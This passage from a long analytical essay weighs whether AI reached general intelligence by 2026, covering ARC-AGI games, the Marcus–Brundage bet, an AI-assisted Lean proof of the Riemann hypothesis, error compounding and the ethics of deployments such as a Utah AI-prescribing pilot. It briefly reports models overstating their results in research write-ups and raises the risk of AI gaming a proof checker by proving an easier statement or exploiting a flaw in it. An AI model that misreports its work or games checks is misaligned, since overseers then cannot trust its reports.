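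Models may also do well on these tests because they were trained on similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes that companies' models absorbed a lot of material resembling its first two tests, on purpose or by accident. Its best evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a grid of bare numbers, reasoned about them using the colours that ARC assigns to each number, though nobody had mentioned those colours. A company could have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones partly to prevent this. But outsiders don't know how Astra was trained, so they can't rule out that it had practised on many games of the same general kind. If it had, its few actions per game would be weaker evidence that it learns efficiently.

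ARC Prize says it warned when it launched the test that a full score would not amount to AGI. That gives it a decent defence if it seems to be doing what annoys Aaronson, choosing a new threshold once AI reaches the old one. It also describes the gap it is trying to measure as a moving target. On that approach, no single ARC test can show that AGI has arrived. The sign would be that nobody can write another one that people pass and machines fail.

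The next version, ARC-AGI-4, might not meet that description. The foundation plans to launch it early in 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can create new ideas. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, regards invention as the main remaining gap. A failure would be informative if the test requires the kind of invention that ordinary people manage every week, such as fixing a gate with the wrong tools, but nearly everyone would fail a test that required ideas on the level of general relativity.

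### A profile of ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to cover much more of human cognition in *A Definition of AGI*. They started from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which psychologists derived from correlations among people's scores on many mental tests. They split each of the model's broad abilities into narrower ones and specified tasks to test them, much as a psychologist would when assessing a patient.

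GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and only 4 out of 10 for visual processing. Both models got zero for storing long-term memories.

These totals are now old, and the total is the least useful part of the method. It depends on a choice to give ten abilities equal weight, and a system could gain 10 points for hearing without improving on its other weaknesses. The profile of scores across the ten abilities is more informative, and in 2025 it showed that the models' worst weakness was an inability to keep what they learned, rather than a lack of knowledge or reasoning.

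Hendrycks and colleagues warn against "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. Their main example is a model that makes up for its inability to form lasting memories by keeping an enormous amount of text in its context window. Compaction looks like another contortion, since it carried Astra through a game without changing the model itself. On this view, Astra's 99.9% is evidence of excellent reasoning but almost no evidence about long-term memory. Someone who judges the whole system could answer that notes count as memory if they work reliably, wherever they are kept.

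### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus also helped to write a test that has nothing to do with psychology. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage published a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. They agreed on ten tasks:

| Roughly whose level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; master the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
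| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write a Pulitzer-level book; write an Oscar-level screenplay; make a Nobel-level discovery; turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide. One system doesn't have to do everything, but ten separate specialized systems won't count, and adapting a system to a task must take no more than about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage left out tasks that need a robot.

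Marcus wrote in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This is weaker evidence against AI than it sounds, because Marcus is a party to the bet, he made this informal tally on the day Astra came out, and no panel had ruled on anything. The bet is judged on whether a task is feasible for AI, so AI doesn't lose merely because nobody has tried it. Some of the tasks also look close. Learning ARC's games in fewer moves than people is a good part of the video-game task, though "almost any new video game" includes far messier ones. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The last task involves the same kind of work, but the bet requires success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

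The bet also sets a much higher standard than Chen and colleagues do. Hardly any human could do eight of these things. Both men agree that success would be strong evidence of generality. But an AI that managed only five might still be more versatile than anyone alive.

### Passed, failed and never run

The AGI Society compared Astra with decades of proposed tests and found that none is generally accepted. For two of the oldest, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, it cites evidence from earlier GPT models rather than from Astra. The Lovelace test requires a machine to produce something that its designers can't explain from its design. It dates from 2001, when programmers could usually explain what their programs did. The developers of an LLM can't fully explain most of its answers, good or bad, so the test has become too easy to be very useful.

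Very few of the newer tests have a pass mark, so it is hard to say that Astra failed any of them. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. Its reported score on AutomationBench was 41.4%. These scores show that Astra's abilities are uneven, but no one has said what score on AutomationBench a generally intelligent system should get.

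Some of the tests have not been run on Astra. The coffee test needs a robot, which Astra lacks. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which machines would have to do the jobs that people are ordinarily paid for. This is the closest of the older proposals to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI's own test, GDPval, consists of professional tasks from many occupations, and its results are the most relevant to that definition. OpenAI's president announced the AGI era, but EconoTimes (2026) notes that the company reported no GDPval result for Astra.

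The AGI Society also points out that lists of what "AI" can now do often combine the achievements of different systems. According to OpenAI, for example, a stronger internal model generated the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Anyone who credits one system with the best performance of every system will conclude that general intelligence has arrived before it has.

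### Could any test persuade both sides?

The results of 2026 changed surprisingly few people's minds. Chen and colleagues announced in February that LLMs had general intelligence, and the next month the best LLM scored 0.5% on games that members of the public could solve. Chen and colleagues could reply that general intelligence doesn't require every ability, and that the test harness had severely limited the models' memory. By September the score was 99.9%, and Marcus and Walsh could reply that the games test only a part of intelligence. Each reply is reasonable, but together they mean that neither a terrible score nor a perfect one on this test could have settled whether LLMs have general intelligence.

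Some people would not accept any test score as sufficient evidence of general intelligence. Dignum thinks machines lack "the essence of being", which a benchmark cannot detect. Hanna and Bender reject the concept of general intelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor would want to see how AI affected the economy.

Tests work better for narrower claims that somebody has committed to beforehand. ARC Prize expected AI to need many more moves than people to learn an unfamiliar game, built a way to measure this, and revised its view within six months. The Marcus–Brundage bet concerns a much larger claim, but a sceptic and an optimist also agreed on the tasks, the threshold and the deadline before either knew the answer. The result could well persuade both of them, and others who think generality is a matter of what a system can do.

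## Which claimed limits of AI have fallen and which remain

Some of sceptics' claims about what AI can't do are now old enough to check. In 2017 Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who disagree about much of AI's future, agreed on seven points about its state and its limits. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations* (Hanssen and Nichele, 2019) quotes the list. One point concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding actions that turn out well. The "model-free" kind does this without predicting what each action will lead to. Another point concerns forward models, the parts of a system that make such predictions.

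Dignum made the other claims in the table, some in her 2019 slides and the rest in *The AI Paradox*.

| Claim | Who and when | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is still in its infancy | Marcus and LeCun, 2017 | Nothing could count against it | Too vague to score |
| Strong AI needs machine learning | Marcus and LeCun, 2017 | All the leading systems depend on it | Holding up |
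| Deep learning is a powerful technique | Marcus and LeCun, 2017 | LLMs are deep learning | Right |
| Deep learning is not enough for cognition on its own | Marcus and LeCun, 2017 | The best results come from networks that also use code, notes and checkers | Disputed |
| Model-free reinforcement learning is not the answer either | Marcus and LeCun, 2017 | Rewards alone have not produced general ability, but they helped LLMs learn to reason at length | Half right |
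| AI needs better internal forward models | Marcus and LeCun, 2017 | Models work out the rules of unfamiliar games, with less evidence about the physical world | Partly met |
| Commonsense reasoning is unsolved | Marcus and LeCun, 2017; Dignum, 2019 | Models answer everyday questions well, but agents still make strange decisions | Mostly fallen |
| AI cannot understand context and meaning | Dignum, 2019 | Models follow long documents and can ask what an unclear request means | Fallen, if it means an ability |
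| AI cannot learn from few examples | Dignum, 2019 | Models pick up new tasks quickly but do not retain them | Fallen within a single task |
| AI struggles with complex reasoning | Dignum, 2026 | Proofs of famous conjectures | Fallen |
| Creativity is uniquely human | Dignum, 2026 | Models have found proofs that experts had missed, but nobody has shown a great AI novel | Partly fallen |
| Empathy is uniquely human | Dignum, 2026 | People have confided in chatbots since ELIZA, but no test detects feeling | Untestable as she means it |
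| Moral discernment is uniquely human | Dignum, 2026 | Very little | Open |

The vaguest claims have lasted best, which is no credit to them. Those that named an ability have mostly fallen, at least in part.

Hanssen and Nichele thought the seven points made it evident that no current method had any form of commonsense reasoning, and they classed "all AI today and in the near future" as weak AI. Even in 2019 that didn't follow, because researchers can make a lot of progress on a problem without solving it.

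Nobody has produced general intelligence by starting with an untrained network and using reinforcement learning alone, so Marcus and LeCun were right about the method by itself. But their remark didn't cover how useful it would be as a second stage of training. Companies later took LLMs that had already learned a great deal from text, gave them problems with known answers, and rewarded the reasoning that led to the right ones.

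Some of the more telling testimony on AI creativity comes from Donald Knuth, who wrote the standard multi-volume work on computer algorithms. Willison (2026) quotes Knuth describing, in March 2026, his shock that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Knuth called it a dramatic advance in "creative problem solving" and thought he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. The problem wasn't famous, but Knuth knew it well and had no reason to overstate the model's achievement.

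### The mathematics of 2026

The best evidence against the claim about complex reasoning comes from number theory. Mathematicians have a good formula, written li(x), for estimating how many primes there are up to a number x. The Riemann hypothesis limits how wrong the estimate can be. If π(x) is the true count, the hypothesis implies that

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

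for every x above 2,657. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate can be off by at most 1.1 million.

AI systems reached the proof in stages. An August paper on the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, names Anthropic's model as its author. According to Claude (2026), the model produced and verified the argument, one person posed the problem and guided the work, and two others take responsibility for communicating it. In October, AI proved a weaker statement, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports. The statement is roughly that the error grows no faster than x raised to some fixed power less than 1, which might be as large as 0.99. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

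He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that expresses a proof so exactly that a program can check every step. Passing this check may mean less than people think, because an AI that has learned to satisfy the checker might prove an easier statement with the same name or exploit a flaw in the checker itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, notes that Lean did have such a flaw and explains which tests to run on AI-written code.

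The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ran those tests within a day. They confirmed that experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of them compiled the code. Two independent tools showed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

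Levent Alpöge and Claude both appear to have contributed to the reasoning behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) emphasises that the collaboration took months and says that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it alone.

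He may be right about this proof, but a doctoral student who takes an approach her supervisor suggested and finishes the proof before the supervisor does has still done some complex reasoning. Lean also could not have found the proof by trying everything. If there were only ten plausible moves at each step, a proof of 100 steps would be one of 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Lean can reject wrong steps, but something else had to propose good ones for it to check.

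Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov, which he sees as an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) instead compares it to Move 37, the Go move with which a program surprised human experts in 2016. Yates thinks people will see the result as the moment AI overtook them in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Deep Blue is a poor comparison because it could only play chess, while Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code. But Marcus makes a stronger point about the tools around the model. Lean could check proofs and draw on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people or more had spent years building. Medicine and business have no comparable library or checker.

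The proof is therefore little evidence of how well models reason when nobody can check the result quickly, and it doesn't show that they can make people understand something. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version would run to about 60,000 pages. (Alpöge first said over 250,000, which Marcus repeated, but later called that figure a joke.) De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to give people insight, so AI hasn't supplied one. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't affect whether the model reasoned, since an argument can be valid even if nobody has read it. Experts have also unpacked the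 October proof, so AI's proofs aren't always unreadable.

Published proofs also leave out failed attempts. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena, OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Marcus (2026) complains in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. The model would be extremely dependable if it had tried 800 problems, and a brilliant but unreliable guesser if it had tried 100,000. It can do complex reasoning in either case, but the difference in reliability would matter a great deal to an employer.

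### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets through 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

LeCun used an argument of this form against LLMs in 2023. He reasoned that if every word carries a small risk of leaving the path to a correct answer, a long answer will almost certainly leave it.

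The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how fast the risk can grow. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. An agent that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the puzzle with seven disks, or 127 moves, 28% of the time. With ten disks, or 1,023 moves, it would succeed about once in 29,000 attempts. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that LLMs could solve small versions of the puzzle but failed completely on large ones. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus recalls having written about this result as a knockout blow. But a model that understood the puzzle perfectly would show much the same pattern if it made errors on 1% of its moves, and a model that can write a short program to make the moves avoids the problem.

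The arithmetic changes if something catches the errors. Let p be the chance of getting a step right and c the share of errors that a check detects. Suppose the agent redoes a step until it passes, and the check never rejects good work. The chance that an accepted step is right is then

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

With p still at 99%, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly is:

| Share of errors caught | Chance of success over 100 steps |
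|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

LeCun's argument assumes that no errors are corrected. With Lean, practically all of them are, which makes a 17-million-line proof possible. Even one uncorrected error per million lines would have left about 17 mistakes in it.

Office work falls in between. A coding agent can run tests to catch its mistakes, but an agent that misreads a lease may get no sign of it for a year. Mistakes also aren't independent. If the agent wrongly notes on the first day that a customer is in Austria, every later check against its notes will confirm the mistake.

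Compounding errors don't explain all of the unreliability. If an agent had the same small chance of failing in every minute of every task, the tasks it completes half the time would be about three times as long as those it completes 80% of the time. Huxiu's figures for GPT-6 Astra, 12 hours and 70 minutes, differ by a factor of ten. Those figures may come from an older model, but a gap that wide suggests that the agent can't do some tasks but easily does others of the same length. Better checking won't help with tasks the agent doesn't know how to do.

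### Guessing when the model doesn't know

An agent that doesn't know whether the customer is in Austria could say so. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models do this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

so it counts only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. In October and November 2026 the firm published these rates:

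| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Such a figure measures how often a model guesses wrongly, rather than declining to answer, on the questions it doesn't get right. People often misread it as the share of the model's answers that are false. Suppose one model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and guesses wrongly on 59 of the other 100, so its rate is 59%. Another gets 500 right and guesses wrongly on 55 of the other 500, so its rate is 11%. Yet only 6% of the answers the first model gives are wrong, against 10% for the second. To know how often to distrust a model, you need both the firm's measure and the share of questions the model gets right.

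The spread from 4% to 59% is good evidence that guessing is not built into LLMs. How much a model guesses depends partly on what developers reward. On an exam that gives a mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, guessing is always better than leaving a blank. If a wrong answer loses a mark, guessing is better only when the chance of being right is above one half. It is just as easy to make a model too cautious, since one that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and be useless.

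Models can also generate clarifying questions before finishing a task. Huxiu describes a demonstration in which OpenAI prompted two models to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The earlier model worked for over 13 minutes and delivered a finished site without any questions. Astra stopped after 20 seconds with a question about which industry the person was moving into. OpenAI chose and edited the example, so it doesn't show how often Astra generates a clarifying question when one is needed.

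### Learning after training

Dignum's 2019 list included learning from few examples as a single item. LLMs can now do part of this, since they can pick up a task within a conversation but don't retain what they learned. Huxiu reports that Astra invented a compact notation to keep track of ARC's puzzle games and then lost it. Nothing carries such inventions from one task to the next, whereas a person who devised a good notation for chess positions would use it again the following week.

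Companies have practical reasons not to let a model keep training as it works. Training adjusts the numbers that store all of the model's knowledge, so teaching it a new customer's filing system can make it worse at French. Millions of people use a single copy of these numbers, so information from one person might appear in a conversation with another. The company would also have to repeat its safety tests every time the model changed.

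For now, agents keep notes and developers release a new model every few months. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's dislike of being phoned before ten, but much less well for skills, such as a joiner's feel for wood, because reading about a skill doesn't restore it.

Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would still learn and reason better. Human-level AI doesn't require that much. It would be enough to match a new employee who improves over her first six months, which the leading models don't do yet.

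### Research without a known answer

AI's success in mathematics does not show that it can do research in general. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a method for training AI. Human researchers had recently found a good one that the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models already had information about the human method, so their attempts were not a valid test of invention, and they still did not fully solve the task.

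This was only one problem, and most human researchers wouldn't have found the method either. But the result agrees with *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the July study by Kirgis and colleagues from Narayanan's team, in which agents managed the engineering but not the research.

Whether a computer can check the answer doesn't fully explain where AI does well, though that is the usual explanation. Training methods can be checked too, since developers can train a model with one and measure how good the model is. The difference may be how much each attempt costs. Lean can reject a bad proof step in seconds, while testing a bad idea about training may take a day of computing, so a model can make far fewer mistakes before the money runs out. If so, cheaper experiments would help, and so would better judgement about which ones to run. Laboratory scientists have the same problem,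 because an experiment can take months.

The inflated write-ups are a separate fault, and in some ways a more worrying one, because a manager can tolerate an agent that fails as long as it reports the failure.

### A shop, and work with the hands

Huxiu also reports on a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved leave requests without accounting for who would staff the shop.

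A loss in the first four months is not unusual for a new shop, and there was no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. The decisions about rent and leave are better evidence than the loss. Any model would answer correctly if asked whether a shop should pay its rent and needs staff. The AI in San Francisco apparently had this knowledge but didn't act on it when it received a reasonable-sounding request. A test that asks questions one at a time would have missed this problem.

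There is even less evidence about physical work. The proofs, the coding agents and the puzzle games all involve work on computers, and the definitions and bets drawn up since 2024 mostly exclude robots. Hanssen and Nichele expected AGI to need a body that lives in an environment. Plumbing needs a body even if general intelligence does not. Developers could download most of what people have written, but there is no comparable record of how hard a plumber's hand turns a corroded valve. A robot also can't undo a burst pipe and try again, so the repeated trial and error that worked in mathematics is much harder to arrange.

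### LeCun's world models

LeCun thinks many of these failures have a common cause. In his view, an LLM knows what people say about the world and not how the world behaves. He wants a system with a forward model in it, a learned function

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

that takes the present state of things and a possible action and predicts the next state. Before a robot waiter turned round with a full tray, it would run the function on several ways of turning and choose one in which the glasses stay put. LeCun doesn't want it to predict every detail. No one can say what shape a spilled drink will make on the floor, and a network that tries to will waste most of its effort. The states should be abstract descriptions that leave such things out, and the system should learn them mainly by watching.

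He has supported this with an estimate of how much children see. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 20 million bytes a second, that makes

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{7} \approx 10^{15}$$

bytes, around 50 times the text used to train the largest LLMs when he did the sum in 2024. Of course, most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, and children who are born blind grow up just as intelligent. The number shows that text is a small part of human experience, but not that a machine needs the rest.

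LeCun has also made predictions that are easier to score. In a 2022 interview, he said that if you push a table, the book lying on it moves too. He claimed that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about what happens to the book. He could reply that describing the book's motion is different from physically handling the book, and he may well be right about robots, but his prediction was that text could not teach the fact at all.

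### Marcus's hybrids

Marcus draws a different lesson from the same failures. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, he describes training small neural networks in the 1990s to copy binary numbers that all ended in the same digit, say 0. The networks learned to copy these and could copy most new numbers that ended in 0, but given 1011, they would answer 1010. They hadn't learned a general rule for copying, because the part that produced the last digit had never been trained to produce a 1.

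People do seem to have rules that apply to anything. Marcus's example is the English past tense. Nobody had used "Gorbachev" as a verb, but English speakers understand at once that Yeltsin "out-Gorbacheved" Gorbachev. Marcus concluded that AI needs both networks and symbols, meaning variables that can stand for anything and explicit operations on them. Researchers call this combination neurosymbolic AI. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus) makes the scholarly case for it, and *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) recommends it as a way to fix unreliability without relying on ever more computing power. Domingos's tensor logic is a related approach.

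LeCun agreed with Marcus about what was missing but rejects this remedy. Scientific American reports his view that neurosymbolic methods are "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that adding hand-made symbolic parts is probably a mistake. He bases this on what he calls the bitter lesson, that methods that just use more computing power have kept beating methods that build in researchers' own knowledge.

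### Do the tools count?

Either side can claim much of what has happened since as a victory. Marcus claims it for his side in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*.

Marcus wrote the post after the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked. Its core was a 3,167-line piece of conventional code, largely if-then rules, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. Marcus recognised this as classical symbolic AI and called the agent's success a massive vindication of what he had been recommending for 25 years. He told the World Science Festival that the industry uses the word "harness" to avoid admitting this.

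He has a point. Early enthusiasts for scaling did suggest that a big enough network would do everything by itself, but the systems that impress people today also run code, keep files and call programs that check their output. As for the seven points from 2017, this supports the claim that deep learning is not sufficient on its own.

But if a long list of if-then rules makes a system neurosymbolic, then nearly any software that contains a neural network qualifies, including a spam filter. Marcus had argued for a more ambitious kind of system, in which symbolic processing does part of the reasoning. Stronger evidence for his view comes from Lean, which does part of the work of a proof, and from the programs that models write for themselves. Even there, the network writes the program, so nobody had to build in the rules of the Tower of Hanoi by hand, as Sutton warns against doing.

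Better models and better harnesses have both contributed to the improvement, and one way to apportion the credit is to change them separately. On ARC's games, OpenAI's score rose steeply with a new model in the standard harness, and steeply again when that model got a better harness. *November Inflection* (2026) similarly attributes the leap in AI programming in late 2025 to a better model together with Claude Code.

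Marcus can therefore claim to have been partly right about how to build AI, but that doesn't make predictions about what AI would be unable to do any more accurate. Someone who said in 2019 that machines couldn't prove deep theorems was wrong, whether the machine that did it was a pure network or a hybrid. Employers and regulators also have to deal with the whole system, including the network and any tools it uses.

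### Which limits are matters of principle?

Some limits in principle are real. An LLM does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it produces, so no amount of training will let it finish an arbitrarily long calculation before it writes the first word of its answer. Developers got round this by letting models write out intermediate steps, which gives them as many rounds of calculation as they have room for. Marcus's copying networks also had a limit, as does any agent that can't check its work. Each argument was sound for one component or set-up, but people wrongly applied it to every system that might contain that component or set-up.

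There is no comparably good argument that any of the remaining gaps must last. Unreliability, guessing and the failure to retain skills look like engineering problems, though not necessarily easy ones. Companies have known for years that models fail to retain skills, and they still rely on notes to compensate. The poor results in open-ended research could be due to cost, judgement or both, and two small studies aren't enough to show which.

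Claims about AI's ability to run a business or do physical work mainly lack tests. Researchers could have several AI systems and several human managers each run the same kind of shop for a full year with the same starting money. OpenAI could publish, at almost no cost, how many problems its model tried before it had 722 papers.

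## How each position judges the ethics of a deployment

Companies and governments already let AI systems prescribe medicine, run a shop and act on live websites, without knowing which of AI's limits will last. To judge such a use, people need some idea of what kind of thing the system is, and those who disagree about that tend to ask different ethical questions about the same deployment.

### Two lists of questions

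When judging a deployment, people who regard AI as a limited tool mostly ask about the humans around it, while people who think general intelligence has arrived, or soon will, also ask about the system itself.

| If AI is a limited tool | If AI is, or will soon be, a general agent |
|---|---|
| Is AI appropriate for this task at all? | What may the system do unasked? |
| Who answers for its errors? | Will oversight keep up as its abilities grow? |
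| Whom does it harm? | Who gains power from it? |
| Do its users trust it too much? | Can people wrong the system itself? |

Suppose a city council wants an AI agent to deal with letters from its tenants. Dignum would first ask whether the council should use one at all, since a tenant with a leaking roof may want a repair more than a prompt reply. She would then ask who pays when the agent promises a repair that never comes, and what happens to tenants who don't write well. Someone who expects AGI within a few years would ask whether the agent can order repairs that nobody requested, and whether staff could review thousands of its decisions a day well enough to spot the bad ones. They might also ask whether the company that supplies the agent would end up running the housing department.

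The lists of questions overlap. Dignum also worries about who gains power, and a laboratory that believes it is building AGI is still responsible for its product's errors. A person's view of AI mainly affects which questions she asks first and which she doesn't take seriously.

### Weak AI, AGI and arguments at cross purposes

Hanssen and Nichele argued in 2019 that debates about AI ethics fail when people don't say whether they mean weak AI or AGI. In their view, talk about AGI swings between utopia and disaster, rests largely on speculation, and draws attention away from systems already in use. They also feared that it would turn the public against useful applications. Imagine a public meeting about a program that flags benefit claims as possible fraud. One speaker warns that machines may escape human control, and another replies that AI has no common sense. Neither helps the audience work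 out whether the program flags disabled people too often, or how someone can appeal.

They drew several other distinctions, which they called demarcations. One is between a method and its application. They thought regulators should control what people do with AI and leave the general technique alone, as regulators already do in other fields: "We regulate lawyers, not Word." Another is between a training algorithm and its data. Like Domingos, they held that the mathematics can't be biased, and they blamed the data. But bias can also come from what developers choose to predict. A company could train a system on accurate records to predict which acne cream patients will reorder, instead of which one clears their skin. The system would then learn most from the patients who can afford to reorder.

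Hanssen and Nichele's comparison of machines with people is more useful. Human drivers are opaque and dangerous, and they doubt that regulators would approve such drivers if somebody invented them today. But people are legally accountable for their mistakes. Hanssen and Nichele think that shifting legal responsibility onto autonomous systems might endanger society more than failing to program the right answer to a moral dilemma.

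The distinction between weak AI and AGI has held up less well, because it has no good place for a system that can do many kinds of work but still falls short of a person. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) uses three categories: weak AI, such as chess computers and route planners; increasingly strong AI, such as flexible chatbots; and AGI, which lies beyond both. The same chatbots would be weak AI in Hanssen and Nichele's scheme. Someone who hears that a system is "only weak AI" may put off questions about its autonomy. This is the opposite of the mistake Hanssen and Nichele had in mind, and it can do as much damage.

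General systems are also harder to regulate by application alone. Laws about lawyers cover what a lawyer does with Microsoft Word, but companies sell the same AI model for thousands of purposes, and an agent may do something that none of its users intended.

### Trusting a system too much

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* that the most worrying short-term risk was people giving AI systems too much autonomy without understanding their limitations. People overestimate how far they can trust programs because they attribute human qualities to them. In a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, she partly blamed the field's vocabulary. Researchers say that a program "reads" or "understands", and they name tests after the abilities they hope to measure. This makes it easy to assume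 that a program with a high score on a reading comprehension test comprehends what it reads.

Like Domingos, Mitchell was more worried about stupid machines than about clever ones. Making the machines more intelligent, as Domingos proposes, may not solve the problem of trust. Suppose an AI gets 2% of its prescriptions wrong, and a doctor who checks them all catches nine in ten of the errors. Two patients in a thousand then get the wrong prescription. A new version halves the error rate to 1%, but the doctor has become used to agreeing with the AI and catches only half the errors, so five patients in a thousand get the wrong prescription.

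Over-trust is therefore a problem both for people who expect rapid progress and for those who think AI is overrated. People who check a system's output probably become less alert when they see an error every month instead of every hour. People can also trust a system too little, as when a doctor harms patients by overruling good advice out of pride. The remedy for both faults is to know how often the system is right about cases like the one at hand.

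### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne. The AI evaluates a patient's symptoms and recommends a medication without an in-person visit to a doctor, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and the service starts at $4.99 a month. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that doctors supervise the AI in three stages. They approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

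Both lists of questions apply to the pilot, though some matter much more than others.

| Question | Answer for the Utah pilot |
|---|---|
| Is AI appropriate here? | Probably for ordinary acne, which is common and has familiar treatments; less so when a rash only looks like acne |
| Who answers for errors? | Nolla |
| Whom might it harm? | Patients it misdiagnoses, perhaps more often those with dark skin, since medical image collections have often included few of them |
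| Do users trust it too much? | Unknown, but patients may mistake the state's permission for a recommendation |
| What may it do unasked? | Very little |
| Does oversight keep up with ability? | It loosens as the number of patients grows |
| Who gains power? | Nolla gains customers and health records, but may not sell the records |
| Can people wrong the system? | There is no particular reason to think so |

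Nolla's contract with the state, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and other parties, 2026), sets out its duties. The contract lasts twelve months and makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and running the service. Nolla can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and it can't imply that Utah endorses the product.

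This meets much of Dignum's demand, since patients know which company has to answer to them. However, the contract preserves the legal remedies of patients, third parties and most of the state government if the AI physically harms somebody, but that clause leaves out the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the licensing laws. A careless doctor can lose her licence in addition to being successfully sued, whereas Nolla's AI has no licence to revoke, although the state can decline to extend the agreement.

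How much could doctors learn from the first 500 patients? Suppose they find no serious errors at all. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of a clean record over 100 patients would be

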